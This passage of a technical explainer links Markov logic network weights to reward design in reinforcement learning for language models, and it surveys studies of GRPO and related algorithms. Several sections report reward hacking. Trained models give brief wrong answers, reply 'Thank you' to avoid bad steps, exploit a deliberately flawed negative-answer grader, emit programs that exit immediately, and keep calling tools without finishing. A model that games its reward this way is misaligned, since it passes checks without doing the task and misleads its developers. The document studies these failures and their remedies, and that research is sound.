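Doubling or halving both weights in this example leaves the limit at one third. The total score grows with n², while the number of ways to colour n objects is only 2^n, so in a large enough domain the score determines the outcome at any overall strength. In reward training, β sets this strength, so for a reward that adds up scores over pairs, a larger β would only postpone the point at which the highest-scoring balance takes over. But when a rule is about one object at a time, such as a weight of w on being coloured, the proportion is 1/(1 + e^(−w)) in a domain of any size.

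### Three networks with nearly equal weights

When objects have relations between them, even the ratios of the weights can be an unreliable guide. In *Random Coloured Digraphs Defined by a Markov Logic Network*, Tousinejad and Koponen (2026) study objects that are either coloured or uncoloured. Any object may have an arrow to any object, including itself. There are eight kinds of ordered pair, depending on whether the first object is coloured, whether the second is coloured, and whether there is an arrow from the first to the second. Each kind has its own weight.

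They describe the behaviour in large domains with what they call the phase function. If α is the share of coloured objects, then

f(α) = α² · ln C_both + (1 − α)² · ln C_neither + α(1 − α) · ln(C_first · C_second)

Here C_both is e^w for a pair of coloured objects with an arrow plus e^w for such a pair without one. C_neither, C_first and C_second are the same sums for pairs where neither object, only the first or only the second is coloured. The worlds with a share α of coloured objects have a combined weight of roughly e^(n²f(α)). As n grows, all the probability concentrates on the values of α where f is highest.

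In their example, the arrow does not affect a pair's weight, so three numbers describe each network. The letter ε stands for any positive number, however small.

| Network | Both coloured | Neither coloured | One coloured | f(α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2ε | ε | 2ε | ln 2 + ε(1 + 2α − α²) |
| B | 2ε | ε | 1.5ε | ln 2 + ε(1 + α) |
| C | 2ε | 2ε | 1.5ε | ln 2 + ε(2 − α + α²) |

Each weight differs by at most ε between any two of the networks. In network B, f rises steadily up to α = 1, so in the limit every object is coloured. In network C, f is equally high at α = 0 and α = 1 and lower in between, so a large domain is either fully coloured or fully uncoloured, each with probability one half.

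Network A also has its maximum at α = 1, but the curve is flat there. Leaving k objects uncoloured multiplies a world's probability by e^(−εk²) whatever the domain size n, while the number of ways to choose those k objects grows with n. With ε = 0.1, the typical number of uncoloured objects is about 10 when n is 100, 20 when n is 1,000 and 50 when n is a million. Tousinejad and Koponen prove that this number grows with the logarithm of n, and that the probabilities of some first-order sentences about the network do not converge as n grows.

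The networks look alike when they are small. With ε = 0.1, the probability that every object is coloured is:

| Network | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6% | under 0.0001% |
| B | 4.4% | 99.5% |
| C | 0.9% | 49.7% |

In network B, colouring one more object adds ε for each of the n objects in the domain, so each object effectively has a weight of εn. With ε = 0.1, that weight is 1 when n is 10 and 10 when n is 100. A smaller ε only means that the difference appears in larger domains. With ε = 0.01, it takes about ten times as many objects to appear.

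For networks of this kind, a designer can tell in advance which case applies by finding the maximum of a quadratic. Tousinejad and Koponen doubt that any reasonably simple theory will cover MLNs in general.

### Dividing the weights by the size of the domain

One remedy is to let the weights change with n. Jain, Barthels and Beetz proposed this in 2010 and recommended using domains of several sizes to learn how the weights should change. Mittal and colleagues instead use a fixed formula. For each statement in a rule, they count the ways to fill in the variables that the statement does not mention, then divide the rule's weight by the largest of these counts. The smoking rule keeps its weight because both of its statements are about the same person. In the friendship rule, Smokes(x) leaves n choices for the other person, so they divide the weight by n.

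Setting the friendship weight to 3.3/n would keep it at 1.1 for three people and reduce it to 0.033 for a hundred. The friendship rule's groundings are then worth 2.2 times as much in total as the smoking rule's, just as they were with three people. Smokers no longer vanish, but they make up only about 3% of the group instead of 27%. Rescaling also weakens the rule's effect on individual friendships. With three people, two who differ in smoking have a 25% probability of being friends, counting each direction separately. With a hundred people and the rescaled weight, this rises to 49%, almost the same as for two people who match.

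Weitkämper identified this as a general weakness. In the alarm example, dividing the weight by n works for the alarm, whose probability now tends to 1/(1 + e^(−w/2)), or 73% at weight 2. But the probability that a given person smokes still tends to 50% at every weight, as it did without rescaling. No single divisor suits both, because the alarm is linked to n people but each person is linked to only one alarm. In a second example, P ∧ Q(x) ∧ R(x, y), the probability of Q(x) tends to 100% without rescaling and to 50% with it, whatever the weight. Weitkämper solves this by switching to models with directed links, where each rule influences only one statement and can use a divisor that fits it.

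Tousinejad and Koponen go further and show that, for every network in their family, dividing the weights by n makes the limit of every first-order sentence 0 or 1, regardless of the weights or the rules. This objection is limited because the rescaled weights can still affect proportions. Dividing the weights of network B by n gives each object an independent weight of ε, so the share of coloured objects is 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), which is 52% when ε is 0.1 and 99.3% when ε is 5. The result doesn't capture this difference because first-order sentences can express that all objects are coloured, or that at least three are, but not that 52% of them are.

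Mittal and colleagues report that rescaling gave significant gains over existing methods on three standard MLNs when they fitted weights on small domains and used them on much larger ones. Chen et al. (2024), in *Understanding Domain-Size Generalization in Markov Logic Networks*, tested several ways to reduce what they call parameter variance, including rescaling and ordinary regularisation, and found better generalisation across domain sizes on four datasets. A projective model can avoid the problem entirely because its predictions are robust to changes in domain size. But Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, could identify only restrictive conditions that guarantee this.

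Koponen asks what would make any particular rescaling the right one, given that weights sometimes keep their influence without it. Weitkämper's practical answer is to consider whether the outcome depends on a number or a proportion. Whether teaching was effective depends on the proportion of good lessons, so the weight should be divided by the number of lessons. But enough good lessons will eventually teach a student to read, so for that outcome the number matters and the weight should stay as it is.

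### When the model chooses the number of cases

For some rewards, the task determines the domain, such as the tests a program must pass or the criteria in a rubric. The results for MLNs apply directly to these rewards. If a weight makes each of 100 functions in a program safe with probability 99.3%, the same weight applied to 1,000 functions will almost certainly leave at least one unsafe. A rubric reward that divides by the total weight is a rescaled network, so each criterion counts for less as the rubric gets longer.

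For many other rewards, the model sets the domain by how many steps, claims or tokens it writes. An MLN defines a separate distribution for each domain size, so a world of three people is never in the same distribution as a world of a hundred. The exponential formula for reward training defines a single distribution over responses of every length, so raising the probability of long responses lowers the probability of short ones.

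Rewording a reward as a penalty makes no difference in a fixed domain, but it does when the number of cases can change. A reward for each satisfied case encourages more cases, and a penalty for each violated one encourages fewer.

For example, suppose that the reference model stops after each step with a probability of 10%, so that its responses have 10 steps on average. Each step is good with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The exponential formula gives these results for a rule weight of 2 (a reward weight of 2β):

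| Reward | Average number of steps | Ten-step responses with no bad step |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 10 | 11% |
| 2 for each good step | grows to whatever limit exists | 72% |
| −2 for each bad step | 3.9 | 72% |
| 2 × share of good steps | 9.6 | 16% |
| 2 if every step is good (the minimum) | 5.8 | 47% |

The sum and the penalty improve each step equally, from 80% good to 97%, but they have opposite effects on length. The average barely affects length or step quality. In a ten-step response, each step has only a tenth of the weight, so the share of good steps rises only to 83%. The minimum improves steps more than the average does but less than the sum or the penalty, and it favours short responses because they have fewer chances to include a bad step.

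Fixed weights also can't keep one rule ahead of another when the number of cases can keep growing. If a correct final answer has a weight of 10 and each good step earns 0.1, a hundred more good steps make up for a wrong answer. The dominance bound requires a maximum number of steps, and a model that can keep writing reaches whatever maximum the developer allows.

### What the KL penalty charges for length

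The KL penalty grows with the length of the response, so one might expect it to prevent this. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm in the penalty is a sum with one term per token. If a policy departs from the reference model by an average of 0.01 per token, the penalty is β for 100 tokens and 30β for 3,000.

For a reward with a fixed range, this limits how much training can change each token. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the best policy has a KL divergence of at most 10 from the reference model, because the penalty for a larger one would exceed any possible gain in reward. That allows an average of 0.1 per token in a 100-token response, but only 0.001 in a 10,000-token response. This is similar to dividing a weight by the size of the domain.

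But the penalty depends on how far the policy departs from the reference model, not on length itself. In the example with steps, the policy can write longer responses by stopping less often. Lowering the chance of stopping from 10% to 1% raises the average length from 10 steps to 100 and the penalty to about 7β. Lowering it to 0.1% raises the average length to 1,000 steps and the penalty to about 100β. Each further step adds roughly 0.105β.

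The penalty therefore subtracts a nearly constant amount for each extra step, while a sum adds a nearly constant reward. If the reward per step is smaller than the penalty, the average length stays finite. For example, a rule weight of 0.1 per good step raises the average length from 10 to 41. If the reward is larger, a longer response is always better, and the formula has no best policy because Z is infinite. The threshold in this example is a rule weight of only 0.13. The average and the minimum can never add more than their full weight, however long the response is, so the penalty for further steps eventually exceeds anything they can add.

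The factuality reward described earlier combines a bounded term, the share of supported claims, with an unbounded one, the logarithm of the number of supported claims. But each additional supported claim adds less to the logarithm than the one before, so a constant penalty per claim eventually outweighs the gain from adding another.

### Evidence from step rewards

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared using the sum of rewards with using the minimum when training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The rewards came from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The usual method credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Their alternative uses the lowest of those rewards and gives no credit for steps after the worst one. To implement this in existing code, they multiply each step's reward by a factor close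 to 1 for the lowest reward and close to 0 for the others, then add the results as usual.

| Training | Average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.5 |
| Step rewards, sum | about 30 (after 80 training steps) |
| Step rewards, minimum | 49.3 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 |
| Step rewards, minimum, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training on the sum collapsed after 25 steps, even with correct answers for a tenth of the problems. The last three scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they do not show what happened later in training.

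Cheng and colleagues partly blame the sum's range, which grows with the number of steps, while the minimum always stays within the range of a single step's score. But the model learned to plan solutions without carrying them out, rather than simply writing more steps as the exponential formula would predict. Steps that discussed how to approach a problem scored higher than steps that attempted it, because an attempt can contain errors. Switching to the minimum also changes which steps are blamed for an error, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the range.

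The minimum failed in the opposite direction. After about 270 training steps, the step rewards rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This happened in every run that relied on step rewards alone. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the design of the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether more steps follow. The rule also encourages this outcome, because a response with no mathematical steps has no wrong ones. This is vacuous satisfaction again, but here the model empties the domain instead of making a condition false. Checking the final answer on 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable.

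A third failure came from how one version of the algorithm compared a response with others to the same problem. It subtracted the other responses' average step reward once for every step, so if two responses had the same total reward, the one with more steps scored lower. The model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step. A model that chooses its own domain can thus change where one case ends and the next begins, as well as how much it writes. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by subtracting per token and dividing by the maximum length, which the model cannot change.

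Checking final answers did not prevent every problem with length. In a run with the step rewards doubled, long and repetitive responses began to reach correct answers after 360 training steps, and training collapsed within five more steps. Giving such responses no reward for correctness helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

Agents that use tools choose how many turns to take. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with a reward for the final result and a weighted reward for the quality of the process. When the process weight was fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the result reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. It did worse than an agent trained on results alone on all but one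 type of task. Reducing the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

Weitkämper's question about numbers and proportions, with the minimum added as a third option, is a reasonable guide to choosing a reward. If every instance does separate harm, as with leaked passwords, the total matters and a penalty per instance is appropriate. If the reader wants a summary to be mostly relevant, the average fits. If one wrong step ruins the whole, as in a proof, the minimum is closest to the aim. Under all three rewards, the model can still gain by changing the number of cases. The penalty and the minimum both favour saying little, and a model can raise an average by padding the response with easy cases. Something outside the model's control has to make up for that, such as a check on the final answer or a list of points the response must cover.

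## How the training algorithm changes the effect of the weights

The exponential formula gives the best policy for a set of weights, but two algorithms that use the same weights can produce very different models. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. The model's average accuracy on three tests fell from 56% before training to 38% after training with GRPO. It ended at 54% with PPO, an older algorithm, and at 53% with GDPO, which differs from GRPO only in how it rescales the rewards.

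### How GRPO scores a response

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, often 8 or 16, and computes the weighted sum for each. It then gives every response the score

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Comparing responses within a group saves developers from training a second network to predict rewards, which PPO needs.

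Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a weight. Suppose one of eight responses is brief but wrong and earns only the auxiliary reward, which has weight w, while the other seven earn nothing. The mean is w/8 and the standard deviation is √7 · w/8. The brief response therefore scores (7w/8)/(√7 · w/8) = √7, or about 2.65, whatever the value of w. A weight of 0.001 pushes the model towards brief wrong answers as hard as a weight of 1 does. A correct answer would also score √7 if it were the only response in its group to earn a reward. In general, if K of n responses earn the same reward and the rest earn nothing, each of the K scores √((n − K)/K).

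The weight matters again once the group contains a correct answer. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, suppose a group has one long correct response, one brief wrong response and six that earn nothing. The correct response scores 2.63, the brief wrong one −0.08 and the other six −0.42 each, so the brief wrong response becomes slightly less likely. The effect of an auxiliary weight therefore depends on how hard the problem is. A model that is right 30% of the time produces no correct answer in 6% of groups of eight, compared with 66% for a model that is right 5% of the time.

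GRPO also has a different end point from the exponential formula. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out the policies at which its updates stop. For large groups, and leaving out the limit that GRPO puts on the size of each update, such a policy satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (R(y) − average of R)/(β · σ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the policy itself. The formula isn't exponential because GRPO estimates the KL penalty in a way that, when the updates stop, has the slope of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. Dividing by σ has a separate effect. It works like multiplying β by σ, so the penalty weakens as the policy settles on one kind of response. Vojnovic and Yun show that changing the penalty estimate and dropping the division together bring back the exponential form.

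In GRPO, unlike in the exponential formula, multiplying every weight by the same factor changes nothing, so only the ratios between the weights matter. For example, if the reference model is right 30% of the time and β is 1, GRPO settles at 74% accuracy whether a correct answer is worth 1 point or 0.01 points, whereas the exponential formula gives 54% and 30.2%. Vojnovic and Yun show that in groups of two, the better response always gets the same positive score and the worse one the same negative score, so the ratios matter only when they change which response ranks higher.

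### Components that vary more count for more

GRPO's score is the total reward shifted and rescaled, so a component influences the score to the extent that it correlates with the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, write this correlation for large groups as

Cov(rᵢ, R) / (σᵢ · σ)

where σᵢ and σ are the standard deviations of component rᵢ and of the total R. For uncorrelated components it is σᵢ/σ. If two of them have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the score are 0.20 and 0.98, and training nearly ignores the first. The exponential formula has the same bias, since the covariance with the total also sets the rate at which a component changes as β falls.

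MO-GRPO removes the bias by normalising each component before adding:

score = Σᵢ (rᵢ − group mean of rᵢ) / (group standard deviation of rᵢ)

Each of K uncorrelated components then has a correlation of 1/√K with the score, or 0.71 for two components. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised the readability score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model answered in simple English instead of Japanese and got a readability score of 0.99. A judge model rated the GRPO-trained model's translations better than the untrained model's 36% of the time. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69, accuracy was 0.66, and the judge rated the trained model's translations better 69% of the time.

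When the same model translated into Chinese, 14.7% of its output was not in Chinese before training, compared with 68.7% after training with GRPO and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Much of this problem came from a readability measure that does not penalize the wrong language. After the researchers added a large penalty for output in other languages, the shares were 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. The judge then preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, and preferred MO-GRPO's to the untrained model's 74.0% of the time.

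Normalising each component with a mean and standard deviation estimated once from earlier data also prevented the problem. This is an ordinary weighted sum in which each weight is one over the component's standard deviation, so better fixed weights were enough in this case. However, the researchers warn that the estimates differ between datasets.

Developers do not always want every reward to have equal influence. In a test where a quality reward favoured longer answers and a second reward favoured answers close to a reference length, MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for conflicting objectives, but it also means that training achieved very little. They list equal weighting as a limitation when one objective matters more than another. A weight applied to a reward before normalisation would have no effect, because normalisation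 divides it out.

GDPO applies the weights after normalising each component, then normalises the result again over the whole batch. Liu and colleagues made this change for a different reason: GRPO gives the same scores to groups that deserve different ones. With two yes-or-no rewards and two responses, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same pair of scores as totals of 0 and 2. Under GDPO the second pair is twice as large. With equal weights, however, GDPO loses the difference between three responses when two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, because the two normalised components are exact opposites and add up to zero. Liu and colleagues give this case as one where GDPO keeps the difference.

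In their mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. Both algorithms reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. The final accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, was:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
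| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO on every model but never beat the untrained model's accuracy. Both methods cut the share of overlong answers from 71% or more to 11% or less, so comparing them with the untrained model on accuracy alone is not entirely fair to them. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, did not solve the problem either. In five runs on a tool-calling task, the model trained that way never learned the required format.

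Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 on the 7-billion-parameter model, and the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, and 12.3% of answers were too long. Each reduction in the weight now produced more overlong answers, as expected.

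### A rising total and falling accuracy

Runs by Yuan and colleagues show how quickly an easy reward can dominate training. The runs used three rewards, for accuracy, format and length, each ranging from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The sum of the format and length rewards therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

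Any response of up to 2,800 tokens received the full length reward, so that reward did not favour brevity as such. But generation stopped at 3,000 tokens, and a response cut off there lost both the length reward and the format reward, which required a closing answer block. A very short response avoided that risk. Yuan and colleagues add that once most responses in a group are well-formatted wrong answers, few correct ones remain for GRPO to reinforce.

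Equal weights also fail the dominance bound. A correct answer that earns nothing else scores 1, and a wrong answer with the right format and length scores 2. To correct this during training, Yuan and colleagues recompute the weights at every step. Each weight is proportional to the product of three factors:

- *Shortfall:* softplus(5 × (average of all components − this component)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z). It is large for a component that lags behind the others.
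- *Volatility:* 1 + standard deviation/mean, which is large for a component that succeeds only occasionally.
- *Progress:* softplus(−5 × recent change), which is large for a component that is getting worse.

The weights then add up to the number of components. Suppose accuracy is 0.10 and format and length are each 0.95, with no recent change. The weight on accuracy becomes 2.87 and the other two become 0.07 each, so the model is trained almost entirely on accuracy until accuracy catches up.

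The table gives averages over the three mathematics tests. The last column adds the three scores with equal weights.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% | 1.38 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 2.26 |
| GRPO, fixed weights 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 45.9% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 2.40 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 2.00 |
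| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 2.25 |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 57.2% | 66.4% | 65.8% | 1.89 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3% | 53.5% | 55.8% | 1.64 |
| PPO, adaptive weights | 57.8% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 1.67 |

The GRPO rows show two separate faults, one in the reward and one in learning. The model trained with adaptive weights is far more accurate than the one trained with equal weights but has a lower equal-weight total. The equal-weight reward therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order, and a perfect algorithm would have had the same incentive. The model trained with fixed weights that favour accuracy is better than the equal-weight model on all three scores, so equal-weight training failed to find a policy that earns a higher equal-weight reward.

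Adaptive weights also helped with questions that require citations, where they raised a Llama model's correctness from 37.4% with equal weights to 65.7%, and its citation score from 81.0% to 85.4%. When the components were three closely correlated scores from a reward model, the gain was about half a point. But most of these results come from single runs, and the table shows the best of the settings that the researchers tried, which ranged in accuracy from 54.5% to 60.7%. The researchers report no run trained on accuracy alone, so it is unclear how much better adaptive weights are than simply ignoring format and length. The method also raises the weight of any component that lags, even if that component is unimportant.

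### Strategies that succeed only some of the time

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain the pull of the easier reward with a small model. Instead of individual responses, the policy chooses among three strategies:

- The null strategy earns neither reward.
- The auxiliary strategy, such as guessing in a few words, always earns the auxiliary reward. With probability η it earns the primary reward as well.
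- The primary strategy, such as reasoning at length, earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

If the training reward is the plain sum, the average reward is 1 + η for the auxiliary strategy and 2η + (1 − η)ρ for the primary strategy. The auxiliary strategy's average is higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is positive unless η or ρ is exactly 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the averages are 1.10 and 1.01. The primary strategy solves 91% of problems and the auxiliary strategy only 10%, but the primary strategy has the lower average because its reward is less certain.

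Li and colleagues prove that, from any starting policy, GRPO makes the probability of choosing the auxiliary strategy approach 1. The theorem covers every way of combining the rewards that treats the rewards alike, gives a higher total for one success than for none, and gives at least as high a total for two successes as for one. The proof replaces each random training update with the average update.

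The proof compares the primary and auxiliary strategies under the same random outcomes. If both strategies would earn both rewards, they tie. Otherwise, the auxiliary strategy always earns one reward, while the primary strategy earns one or none. Since a response's score rises with its own reward, the auxiliary strategy has the higher average score whatever the current policy is. The policy therefore stops using the null strategy first, and then the primary one.

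From a starting mix of 50% null, 5% auxiliary and 45% primary, the primary strategy grows at first, and the auxiliary strategy takes about 10,000 updates to reach 99%. The early stages of such a run can be misleading, because accuracy would rise before it fell.

An algorithm that followed the exact average reward would also end at the auxiliary strategy, so the theorem is about the reward rather than about GRPO. The algorithm matters when the weights differ. Exact training chooses the primary strategy whenever the auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, is below ρ. For GRPO with groups of eight and η = 0, Li and colleagues computed the limit numerically:

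| Success rate ρ | Exact training | GRPO, starting 85% primary | GRPO, starting 60% auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none |

GRPO tolerates a larger auxiliary weight than exact training on easy problems, but a smaller one on hard problems. At a success rate of 0.2 or lower, even a weight ratio of 0.001 leads to the auxiliary strategy from both starting points. This happens because of the √7 effect: in groups without a primary success, the size of the auxiliary weight makes no difference. Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

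### Every combination that Li and colleagues tested

The experiments used Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps with a limit of 512 tokens per response. The auxiliary reward was for answers under 200 tokens in one setting and for a negative final answer in the other. Rewarding negative answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems, simulates a flaw in a grader. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems.

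| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 6.8% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Correctness only | 31.0% | 50.3% | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| Equal sum | 11.9% | 20.7% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 15.5% | 20.0% | 2.7% | 49.2% |
| Equal sum, Dr. GRPO | 14.4% | 19.6% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Each component normalised (MO-GRPO) | 13.7% | 20.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
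| Lower of the two rewards | 12.5% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 3.7% |
| Soft version of the lower reward | 12.5% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Auxiliary reward as a constraint | 12.7% | 20.6% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Distance from the group's Pareto front | 13.7% | 19.4% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Auxiliary reward dropped at random | 16.6% | 20.3% | 2.8% | 48.8% |
| Equal sum, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
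| Equal sum, KL penalty with β = 1 | 7.3% | 5.4% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Auxiliary reward only if correct (the gate) | 28.2% | 43.8% | 31.4% | 51.0% |

With the equal sum and the brevity reward, responses shrank to about nine tokens, just enough for a guessed number. These guesses were still more accurate than the untrained model's answers, probably because most of those answers hit the 512-token limit. In the other setting, the models gave negative answers nearly 100% of the time.

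Per-component normalisation did not help in any of the four cases. Both rewards here are yes-or-no checks, so there was no difference in scale for it to correct. The soft version of the lower reward is mathematically the same as the sum when both rewards are yes-or-no, so the small differences between those rows indicate how much results vary from run to run.

With the 0.9/0.1 weighting, every correct response scores at least 0.8 more than every wrong one, which easily meets the dominance bound. Rewarding negative answers at this weighting worked on the 4B model, where accuracy was only a point lower than with training on correctness alone, but it failed completely on the 1.7B model. Rewarding brevity failed on both models. In a sweep of auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model, lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost only negative answers and an accuracy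 of 2% to 3%.

Groups without a correct answer were common. Before training, the 1.7B model solved only 14% of problems within four attempts, which implies that between 74% and 86% of groups of eight had no correct answer. The 4B model started no better but learned faster. After training on correctness alone, it solved 63% of problems within four attempts, compared with 48% for the 1.7B model. This faster learning may be why the same weighting worked for the 4B model.

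A KL penalty with β = 0.01 was too weak to prevent the collapse, and one with β = 1 stopped the models from learning much. The researchers tried no values in between.

Taking the lower of the two rewards gives no reward for brevity alone, so the theorem does not cover it. But it also gives no reward for a long correct answer, so a model that can't yet reason within 200 tokens gets more reward by guessing. When the second reward is for negative answers instead of brevity, the rule gives a reward only on the 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative.

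Other models mostly followed the same pattern. On Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the equal sum with negative answers cut accuracy from about 77% under correctness-only training to between 6% and 7%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model matched correctness-only training for most of the run before falling to 4.4%, so a shorter run would not have shown the drop. In programming tasks, no correct program finished within 3 milliseconds, and an auxiliary reward for meeting that limit produced programs that exit immediately. The brevity results varied more. On the Llama models, several combinations kept accuracy between 55% and 62% because the models learned to reason within the shorter limit.

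### The gate

The reward in the last row of the table makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one:

R = correctness × (1 + λ · brevity) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, as in the table, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a brief correct one 1. This reward is close to the conditional length reward of Liu and colleagues. Li and colleagues prove that in their model it leads to the primary strategy from any starting policy and for every positive λ, if the primary strategy sometimes succeeds. A response that earns only the auxiliary reward now has the lowest reward in its group, so its score is never positive.

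The gate prevented the collapse in every test. With negative answers, it matched correctness-only training. With three rewards (correctness, brevity and negative answers), it kept 25.5% accuracy on the 1.7B model, where the equal sum fell to 1.6%. It also kept some of the benefit of the brevity reward, with answers 33% shorter on the 1.7B model and 44% shorter on the 4B model than with correctness-only training.

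Rewarding brevity still lowered accuracy, by 2.8 and 6.5 percentage points on the Qwen models and by 11 and 14 points on the Llama models, because the formula can favor brief guesses over reasoning. A strategy that always answers briefly and is right with probability p earns p, while one that always answers at length and is right with probability q earns q/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, guessing earns more than reasoning if it is more than half as accurate. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the primary strategy earns both rewards as often as the auxiliary strategy does. In the brevity experiment on the 1.7B model, 39% of responses under the gate were brief and wrong, compared with 7% under correctness-only training.

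Accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% for values of λ from 0.25 to 4, with no clear trend, even though a smaller λ should make this exchange less attractive. GRPO's division is a likely reason for this too, because λ has no effect unless a group contains both a brief correct answer and a long one.

To use the gate, developers must choose which reward is primary. Li and colleagues automate this choice by training a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and picking the reward whose copy moved least from the original, measured by KL divergence per token. This method picked correctness in every setting, and the other reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far. They note that a small movement does not guarantee that a reward matches the true objective. Most developers already know which reward is primary, so the gate is more useful than the method for choosing it.

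All the auxiliary rewards in these experiments are artificial, and the negative-answer reward is a deliberate flaw. The theory covers two yes-or-no rewards and three strategies, without a KL penalty. The experiments are strong evidence that such a collapse can happen under most common ways of combining rewards, but they don't show how often it happens with the rewards developers use.

### What the exponential formula predicts

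The formula does not predict these collapses if each world is a single response. At a small β, the best policy mostly writes brief correct answers, as in the earlier example with four kinds of response, but training produced brief wrong ones.

But a model often cannot pick out its correct responses directly. If it can only choose a strategy s, without changing how often each strategy succeeds, the same derivation gives

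π*(s) = π_ref(s) · exp(average reward of s / β) / Z

so the strategies become the worlds. Take the 1.7B model trained on correctness and brevity as an example of guessing, and the one trained on correctness alone as an example of reasoning. Guessing earns 0.12 for correctness and 1.00 for brevity, a total of 1.12. Reasoning earns 0.31 and 0.11, a total of 0.42. At β = 0.1 the formula multiplies the odds of guessing by about 1,000, and the predicted result is now brief wrong answers.

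The same calculation shows which collapses the reward itself encouraged. For each weighted sum used as a training reward, the table uses the held-out scores that Li and colleagues report to calculate the reward for two models, one trained on correctness alone and one trained on that weighted sum. The equal weights are 0.5 each.

| Setting | Equal weights: correctness-only model | Equal weights: weighted-sum model | 0.9/0.1: correctness-only model | 0.9/0.1: weighted-sum model |
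|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, 1.7B | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Brevity, 4B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Negative, 1.7B | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Negative, 4B | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

With equal weights, the collapsed model gets more reward than the correctness-only model in every row. Markov logic predicts this kind of gaming once the worlds are strategies, and a better algorithm would not prevent it. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the correctness-only model gets more reward in every row, yet three of the four runs collapsed. These runs had no KL penalty, so the best policy was the one with the highest average reward. Training on correctness alone had found a better policy from the same starting point. The formula does not predict these three collapses under any choice of worlds. They depend on which reward the model learns first and on what GRPO does with groups that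 contain no correct answer.

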